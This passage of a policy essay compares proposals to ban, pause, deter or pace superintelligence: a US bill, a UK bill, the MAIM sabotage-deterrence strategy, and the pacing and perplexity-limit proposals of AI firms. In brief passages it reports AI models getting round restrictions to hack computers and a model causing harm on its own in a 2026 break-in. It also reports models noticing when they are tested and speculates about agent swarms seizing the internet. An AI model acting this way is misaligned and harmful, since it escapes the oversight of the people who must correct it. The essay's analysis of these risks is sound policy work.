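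Food & Water Watch, an environmental group better known for campaigns about water, farming and, recently, data centres, has restated the bill's aim in a petition for its members. Its support extends the cause beyond people who worry about AI itself, but the bill would do little directly for a member whose main complaint is a nearby data centre. The pause limits training, so a company could still build a new data centre to run older or smaller models.

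### Would the bill ban AI already in use?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would criminalise today's AI for what future systems might do. He cites the sponsors' press release, which warned that current models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as traits of the systems it would ban. If the release is accurate, the leading companies already have banned systems.

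Part of this objection is easy to answer, because the law often forbids things for what they could do. People may not keep nerve gas at home, even if they have never hurt anyone with it. A government that waited for superintelligence to cause harm might not get another chance to stop it. If the sponsors are right about the danger, only a ban on capabilities would come in time.

The charge that the bill covers existing systems is harder to rebut. The bill mentions systems that "greatly accelerate" the process of AI research, so partial help can count if it is large enough. This weakens the argument that automating "the process" means doing all of it, which would exclude a system that does a quarter of the work under supervision. That argument also wouldn't answer the charge as it applies to the hacking trait.

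The sponsors may accept that the bill covers current models and argue that those models are already dangerous. Casar said at the launch that the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, and one of his examples was AI that develops new AI in place of humans. This position is coherent, but it makes the bill's title misleading. A voter who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence will probably not expect the ban to affect a chatbot she uses at work. The sponsors would do better to say openly which existing products would have to change or disappear.

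They could also narrow the text so that a listed trait counts only above a measured level of ability, or only in models over the computing threshold, which would exempt the poker program. Either change would show companies more clearly what they may build, but it would also give developers a reason to stay just under the limit.

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. He would bar uncontrolled self-improvement until people have better control of the situation, which sounds like a conditional prohibition. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill. That doesn't answer Schlangen, because speeding up AI research is one of the traits current models show most clearly.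 A short bill that used the same phrase would have the same problem.

The bill's breadth may lose it the support of people such as Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI. He praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, so he does not dismiss the danger.

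### The race with China

The other main objection is that an American ban would give China the lead. The week the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

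The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world, and the new department would work on them with the State Department. It also calls for coordination with allies and for export controls. But the pause would begin in the United States immediately, whatever China did. PauseAI says in its funding appeal that it never asks for such a unilateral pause.

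How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts. MIRI's drafters expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months, and a new department might well need longer than that to write its rules. Export controls could slow China down by denying it the best chips, but China might then be less willing to sign an agreement with a country trying to hold it back.

In an interview clip in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar replies that the United States should seek agreements as it did during the Cold War. Two Cold War examples give him some support. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere if other countries also refrained, and a treaty against such tests followed within two months. In 1969 Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banning them followed in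 1972.

Neither case is fully reassuring. Kennedy's promise held only as long as other countries kept to it, while the pause in the bill has no such condition. The Soviet Union signed the treaty on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States could survive that deception because it still had nuclear weapons, but it could not survive a similar deception about AI if Trump is right that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

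MIRI and ControlAI give a stronger reply, which is that no country gains by being first to build something nobody can control. This reply works much better against critics of the permanent ban than against critics of the pause. Models well below superintelligence are already valuable to armies and companies, and the United States would lose ground in those models during the pause even if no one ever built a superintelligence. Anyone who supports the pause has to think that loss is worth accepting.

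Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, has asked for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. This would be easier to reach than a treaty against superintelligence, and the two governments could build on it later.

### Sobel's bill in Britain

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an MP who is not a minister introduced it. It builds on ControlAI's draft, which covers superintelligence and its precursors, as the American bill does. The draft has no equivalent of the American bill's plan for a new cabinet department.

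The duty to lead negotiations for an international agreement matters more in the British bill than its counterpart does in the American one. Most companies that openly aim at superintelligence are in the United States, so a law that binds only developers in Britain would leave most of the danger in place. It would still affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the forbidden work to California, outside Parliament's jurisdiction. A domestic ban would at least show other countries that the British government was serious about what it asked of them.

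Introducing a private member's bill is largely a formality, and an MP can do it before the full text is ready. MPs first properly debate the bill's principles at second reading, normally on one of the few Fridays that the House of Commons sets aside for such bills each session. A bill that isn't reached for debate can go forward only if no MP calls out "object", which is why most private members' bills fail without a vote.

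The government could rescue the bill by giving it parliamentary time or by copying its contents into a government bill. The parliamentarians who urged the prime minister to adopt the text asked for roughly this. A British government with a majority can usually pass what it wants, so Sobel mainly has to persuade the prime minister and his cabinet, whereas Sanders and Casar have to get their legislation through both chambers of Congress and past the president.

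### After the midterms

The American bill was still in committee in the autumn, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections improves its chances of getting a hearing, since the party that controls a chamber also controls its committees. The Associated Press had reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that could not agree on even much weaker rules.

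Even after a hearing, the bill would be far from becoming law. Most bills need sixty of the hundred votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Sanders would need Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. The bill would have him create a department to control AI and then negotiate with other governments about it, but he told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

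Some Republicans may be open to parts of it. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon already agree in opposing data centres, and Bannon signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition. Casar evidently has such people in mind when he talks of a "skinny" bill. That bill would drop the cabinet department, which Reason's readers and others dislike, and keep the restriction that matters most if self-improving AI is the most likely route to superintelligence.

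The 2028 presidential election gives both sponsors another reason to persist. Potential candidates, including Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, were already publishing AI plans in September 2026. A bill that can't pass under Trump could still make Democratic candidates say whether they want the permanent ban, the pause or only the department.

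## The Center for AI Safety's strategy of deterrence

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, promotes deterrence, without a ban, as a way to prevent dangerous superintelligence. Under a strategy its director co-wrote in March 2025, governments would threaten to sabotage any rival state's attempt to gain a decisive lead through AI. Most AI development would continue, and states might eventually build superintelligence slowly while monitoring each other.

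### Missions that name a risk

CAIS gives its mission as "to reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". A ban on superintelligence would serve that mission if it worked, but so might better training methods, safety rules or a military stand-off, so CAIS could change its policy without changing its mission. ControlAI, by contrast, tells donors that it must secure an international prohibition, so it would need a new plan if a ban proved unworkable. CAIS also aims to ensure "the safe development and deployment of AI", which implies that AI development will continue.

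Much of CAIS's work is technical. It provides computing power to about 100 safety researchers, counts 170 research papers from its programmes and has trained 300 students. This work does not depend on whether governments ban superintelligence, so people can support it whether or not they favour a ban.

CAIS's broad mission gives donors little indication of which policies it will favour. Its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that deals with lawmakers, is more specific. It promotes policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against AI-related threats to national security. Someone who wants every country, including the United States, to slow AI development could endorse CAIS's mission but would struggle to endorse the Action Fund's.

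Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, assumes superintelligence will arrive and studies "how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems". It expects that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into years. It wants to reach "really good futures" as well as avoid catastrophe.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to expand the group and cover its costs until June 2027. The group planned to study how to stop a small group from using AI to stage a coup, what character AI systems should have, whether people could make deals with AI systems to lower the risk of a takeover, and who should govern outer space. The work on coups would matter even under a ban on superintelligence, since weaker AI might help a plotter, but much of the rest would become less urgent. Coefficient Giving recommends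 Forethought to donors. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it was also MIRI's largest contributor, so a funder can evidently support both preparations for superintelligence and efforts to stop it.

### The three parts of the strategy

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They worry that a state could use superintelligence to dominate all other states, that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that humans could lose control of it. They propose deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness in response.

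Most of the debate about the paper concerns deterrence, which is aimed at rival states. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting the files that make up a trained model, and building safeguards into AI systems. The CAIS Action Fund has pursued this in Congress by backing the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on AI chips. Its statement, *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act*, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. MIRI's draft treaty would also track chips, but to limit what anyone may train.

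Competitiveness means building up American strength, especially in chipmaking. The CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* warns that the United States relies almost entirely on Taiwanese factories for its AI chips, so a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could leave the country far behind. The paper also recommends laws to govern AI agents.

Nonproliferation and deterrence conflict over security. Nonproliferation requires AI companies to keep their models from terrorists, but deterrence works only if foreign governments can see into the companies' projects and disrupt them. The two aims are compatible if security is strong enough to stop a terrorist group but too weak to stop a great power. Companies would have to keep their security within that range as attackers improved, perhaps with the help of AI.

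### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The paper calls its form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which a country that attacks can expect to be destroyed in return.

The argument for deterrence begins with the claim that rival states have reason to fear a project to build superintelligence whether it succeeds or fails. A state that had superintelligence to itself might quickly invent weapons that could defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, would not trust an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful purposes. If the builder lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too.

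Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated recursive self-improvement. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China's lag of about six months may not be decisive at today's pace. But if a recursion made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate.

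A rival would also have to notice the recursion in time. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could, because security at most AI companies is lax and spies can learn what happens inside. They add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

The response could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. Wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI are at the top of this "escalation ladder". The lower rungs would give the other government a chance to back down.

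A government that expected rivals to wreck its project before completion would have little reason to start it. Both sides might then prefer to agree on limits and let inspectors check compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some means of detecting and stopping cheating. They want the threat of sabotage to push governments to negotiate, whereas MIRI would negotiate a halt with verification and keep force as a last resort.

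For deterrence to last, each side has to leave its AI projects exposed to attack. Governments would avoid fortifying data centres and would build them in remote places, so that an attack would kill few people. They would also talk regularly about which projects they considered intolerable.

The United States would also have to accept this exposure. *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, warning that it would typically lead to extreme escalation. That is hard to reconcile with how the authors and their allies present the strategy to Americans. Their TIME article for the public, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes MAIM as a framework "to maintain strategic advantage". The CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* urges policymakers to adopt the strategy "to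 ensure U.S. leadership". Both acknowledge that the threat applies to any state. Still, an American lead large enough to make the country feel safe might also provoke an attack.

### When the threat works

A simple game shows what must be true for the argument to work. State A leads in AI and decides whether to hold back or bid for dominance. State B sees the choice, then either stands by or sabotages A's project. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, with zero representing the status quo.

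| | B stands by | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −5, −4 |
| A bids for dominance | 10, −10 | −5, −4 |

If A bids, B loses 10 by standing by and only 4 by sabotaging the project, so B chooses sabotage. A foresees this and knows it would lose 5 by bidding and nothing by holding back. It therefore holds back, B has no reason to attack, and neither side loses anything.

This result depends on sabotage always working. Suppose it works with probability *p*, and that when it fails, A gains 10 and B loses 14 (10 from domination and 4 from the attempt itself). A can then expect 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 10 − 15*p*, from a bid, which is negative only if *p* is above 2/3. B can expect −4*p* − 14(1 − *p*), or −14 + 10*p*, from sabotage, which is better than −10 if *p* is above 2/5.

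So if sabotage works between 40% and 67% of the time, B will carry out its threat and A will bid for dominance anyway. They end up in the conflict the threat was supposed to prevent, even though neither government has misread the other or behaved irrationally. A bigger prize makes this more likely. If A values dominance at 45 instead of 10, it will hold back only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time.

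The threat also fails if B is too afraid to carry it out. If B thinks sabotage might start a nuclear war and rates the harm from sabotage at 12, it will prefer being dominated by A, and A can treat the threat as a bluff.

A different problem arises if B cannot tell whether A is bidding. Suppose again that sabotage always works. B loses 4 if it attacks, whether or not A is bidding. If B stands by, its expected loss is 10 multiplied by the chance that A is bidding. B will therefore attack once that chance passes 40%, even though at that point A is probably not bidding. If A expects an attack whatever it does, it gains nothing by holding back.

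All this assumes that A would control what it built. Suppose A saw an even chance of losing control and valued that outcome at −30. The bid would then be worth −10, and A would hold back without any threat from B. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who also used game theory to study a race to superintelligence, concluded that it would be self-defeating, partly because it raises the risk of losing control, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. Explaining the danger to governments could therefore help deter them from racing, as MIRI and ControlAI hope.

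### Seeing a bid in time

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less hardware than its American competitors. A state might therefore miss a rival's breakthrough. It might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and think the rival was trying to build superintelligence.

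Arnold adds that frontier work is spread across many companies and sites, and that spying can itself raise tensions. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. Each side would have reason to hide or understate its progress, since that is the easiest way to avoid sabotage.

Governments also have no precise line to debate yet. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, because by then a company already has the systems it needs.

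Anthropic's figures for 2026 support the complaint about small steps. AI's share of the company's research grew over several months, and none of those months looks like the start of a recursion. A foreign government would have to decide whether to act when that share reached 50%, when it reached 90%, or only when the last human researcher stopped contributing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise line. Generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Both points are fair, but a policy of acting on suspicion makes each mistake more damaging, so its supporters need to show that the inspections they hope for would be in place before a mistake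 happens.

MIRI thinks this part of the plan is circular. A state is supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it may not know when to make the threat. To avoid this, the state would have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which other governments would regard as blackmail.

### Sabotage that fails or escalates

Even a government that spotted a bid might be unable to stop it. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, since developers can return to a saved version of a model and replace damaged equipment. Stuxnet, the best-known attack of this kind, probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's reviewer had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. The sample is small, but the outcome resembles the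 middle range of the payoff example, where B attacks and A continues anyway.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it does not stop the project. A government determined to race would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow its research. By ignoring repeated warnings, it would also show its rivals that it was hostile. But those rivals would then have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something much more violent.

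*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Under MAIM, states are therefore supposed to leave their data centres unfortified. But each state has an incentive to fortify them anyway, because a state with better-protected projects can threaten its rivals' projects without putting its own at risk.

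The American warning about cyberattacks also counts against MAIM. If the possibility of nuclear retaliation deters China from attacking the power grid, it may also deter China from attacking an AI data centre. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja can say that small early attacks would carry less risk, but small attacks are also the most likely to cause only a delay.

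### How much MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and find that AI lacks them or may lack them:

| Feature | Nuclear attack | Struggle over superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch | Many small advances |
| Visibility | Incoming missiles are easy to see | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge |
| Known attacker | Yes | AI-assisted attacks could be hard to trace |
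| Ability to respond after being attacked | Very likely | Unclear |
| Response achieves its purpose | Very likely | Projects may recover |
| Control of the weapon | Weapons do nothing by themselves | AI may escape control |
| Shared understanding of the rules | Strong | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which they made mainly to explain the idea. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project before it becomes dangerous instead of waiting to be attacked. It therefore doesn't need to be able to retaliate afterwards, and it can deter a rival that doesn't know who would carry out the sabotage. This answers the objections in two or three rows of the table. The risk of losing control may also help their case, since it gives other countries another reason to intervene. It is still difficult to set red lines, detect dangerous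 projects and sabotage them reliably.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He writes that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

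Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. This comparison fits the structure of MAIM better, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A government willing to bomb Iranian facilities might hesitate to bomb a data centre in China.

### Protection instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence, keep its AI competitive and make society more resilient, partly by hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, which is the opposite of what MAIM requires. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, as well as developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.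 Their strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it.

The choice between threats and protection depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of uneven advances and thinks no country would reach a point where it could impose its will on the rest. Many discoveries would still need years of testing and manufacturing. He therefore worries more about separate dangers accumulating, such as AI-designed pathogens and models that cause harm on their own. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a model caused harm on its own, and sabotage by China would not have remedied it.

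If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about recursion, Mazarr's approach could fail badly. A well-protected project could pull far ahead before anyone could interfere, and resilience against hackers and terrorists would do little against a state with superintelligence. MIRI agrees that this danger exists but would set the limit much earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, where foreign governments can see more and have more time to act. That limit would also delay some useful AI, which MAIM is meant to avoid.

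### What the strategy would prevent and permit

MAIM targets bids for dominance and projects that rivals consider reckless. A state could continue to release chatbots, use AI in medicine and let AI assist its researchers. It could also build superintelligence if others were advancing at about the same speed and trusted its precautions. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the arrangement to hold for some years, until states can move to a better-verified one. Under MAIM, rival governments judge whether a project is acceptable, so there is no equivalent of the scientific consensus that the Future of Life Institute wants.

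It is unclear whether the paper is a forecast of this arrangement or a recommendation for it. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's critique, conceded that it could have been clearer and said it was both. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney treats the two questions separately. For the forecast, he estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal judgements, and even if all three happen, AI may be slowed by only half a year.

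Delaney says whether such an outcome is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help with alignment, and how a future shared with China compares with one that the United States dominates. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long delay might accept some risk of war and leave American data centres exposed, while someone who mainly fears nuclear war might fortify them. Research on verification is worthwhile under either view.

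The strategy is weakest when two countries are equally careless. If American and Chinese projects advanced at the same pace with equally poor safeguards, neither country would be gaining on the other, so neither would have reason to intervene for fear of domination. Each could still threaten to sabotage the other's project because of the risk of losing control of the AI, but its own project would pose the same risk, and the other country would probably ask it to stop its own project first.

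## The AI developers' proposals for pacing and limits

Some AI companies have proposed that all developers take the same precautions, as a remedy for a race in which they are all equally careless. These companies still intend to build more capable AI, and want to prevent only superintelligence built without adequate safeguards. They prefer pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development without halting it.

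### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

The companies' employees took up the idea before their leaders did. In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies were signing a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a record by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm of agents with equally bad aims could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the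 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so he thought researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show what can go wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. His account of what researchers could have learned in 2023 is reasonable, but it leaves out governments, which could have used a pause to write rules.

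Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want to wait for legislation, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

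Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he agreed with Amodei. None of this settled how much any company would slow down or how the others could tell whether it had.

### Pachocki's yardstick

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress across companies with a statistic called perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they can monitor their models better.

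Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to guess the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To calculate perplexity, researchers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

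log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, and the log-perplexity is about 1.39. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. For example, a model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

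Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they help its competitors. The middle column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. The conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
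| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, though he does not know which |

Pachocki argues that major new abilities have come with these steps, even though the steps look tiny. He thinks the next improvements could arrive quickly because AI may start to find better pretraining methods. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year when, after one upgrade, they suddenly began producing many solutions. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment research would keep up.

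The comparison with mathematics is suggestive, but a new training method has to be tried on expensive computers, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without running anything. Pachocki acknowledges that his field depends more on experiments, but replies that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. He gives the example of developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, partly because models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

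A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a limit on computation, which is that it wouldn't weaken as pretraining methods improve. Better methods lower the perplexity score, so the limit would still catch the models they produce. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made much the same point in a personal capacity, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Companies could also get advance warning that a model would reach the limit, since OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final score from much smaller training runs.

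### Why the scores are hard to compare

Equally good models can have different perplexities if their companies divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/64. If another company's model gave the same text the same probability but divided it into six tokens, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. That is half the first model's score, although neither model predicted the text any better. OpenAI has changed how it divides text since GPT-4, and thezvi notes a concern that its graph may not correct for this.

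Researchers can solve that problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens. The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. Rivals cannot use that code, and according to Infocom, outsiders cannot use it to verify the figures. A model trained on a lot of code will also predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. Pachocki says the ability to predict code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Microsoft's head of AI agrees that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

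A shared test set would fix much of this, but a company close to a limit would have a reason to want a bad score. It could get one by leaving some text similar to the test's out of its pretraining data.

The more serious weakness is that perplexity does not measure progress made after pretraining. Developers have found that a model solves far more problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This does not make it better at predicting a fixed piece of text, so its perplexity stays the same. Pachocki lists this among the drawbacks. As thezvi reads OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2.

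OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and those might catch such gains. But Pachocki turned to perplexity partly because ordinary tests go out of date quickly.

It is also unclear which abilities a given score implies. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in response to the graph. Language is partly unpredictable, so there must be a lowest possible score, but nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability. If so, evenly spaced limits on the score would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

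### OpenAI's two principles

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's general position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

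The limit relative to people is the more surprising proposal because of their reason for it, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

Suppose an aligned system runs a country's electricity grid and redesigns it every hour for reasons no engineer can follow. It does what the engineers would want, and they can still switch it off. But they can't tell when they should, and switching it off would cause a blackout. Like Aguirre's fern in charge of General Motors, the engineers have only nominal control.

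While most arguments for preventing superintelligence begin with the fear that it will have the wrong goals, OpenAI argues that one with the right goals may still be unsafe, because the gap between it and its overseers is itself dangerous. By this reasoning, solving alignment would not be enough. In this one respect OpenAI is stricter than MIRI's drafters, who would eventually allow a single, closely monitored project to build superintelligence if alignment were solved and governments could prevent misuse. OpenAI is closer to the Future of Life Institute, whose statement requires superintelligence to be controllable as well as safe.

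However, OpenAI says the limits can rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases. If a perfectly aligned system could still be beyond control, more confidence that a system is aligned is no reason to let it get further ahead of people. Better tools for understanding AI would be a reason, and so would an increase in human ability, which OpenAI also mentions. But it does not say whether human ability includes what people can do with the help of AI. If it does, every new model raises human ability and therefore the limit on the next model.

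Perplexity is also the wrong measure for this limit, because it shows how models compare with each other but not how far a model is ahead of people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at next-token prediction than even small language models. By this measure, AI surpassed humans years ago, when few people were worried about controlling it.

OpenAI wants limits on how superintelligent AI may become, not a ban on superintelligence. Altman wrote in a post that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Someone who thinks the right answer is "not at all" could make that case within OpenAI's framework, but neither Altman nor the company has proposed a vote, a treaty or any other way to decide. In an earlier text, Altman,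 Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever also wanted the limits on superintelligence set democratically, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

The threshold principle resembles a conditional ban. A company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop, perhaps forever. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. How strict the principle is depends on who judges the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute would wait for broad scientific consensus, while OpenAI wants shared standards that leave room for "some degree of judgment".

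### Amodei's speed limit

A few hours before OpenAI's post appeared, Amodei had published proposals for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes them as follows:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of a model before they train it or use it internally.
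- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it judged unsafe.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

In June, Anthropic had published a milder framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for published test results, regular risk reports and independent evaluation. It would have let states regulate only matters outside the federal law's safety functions. In November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

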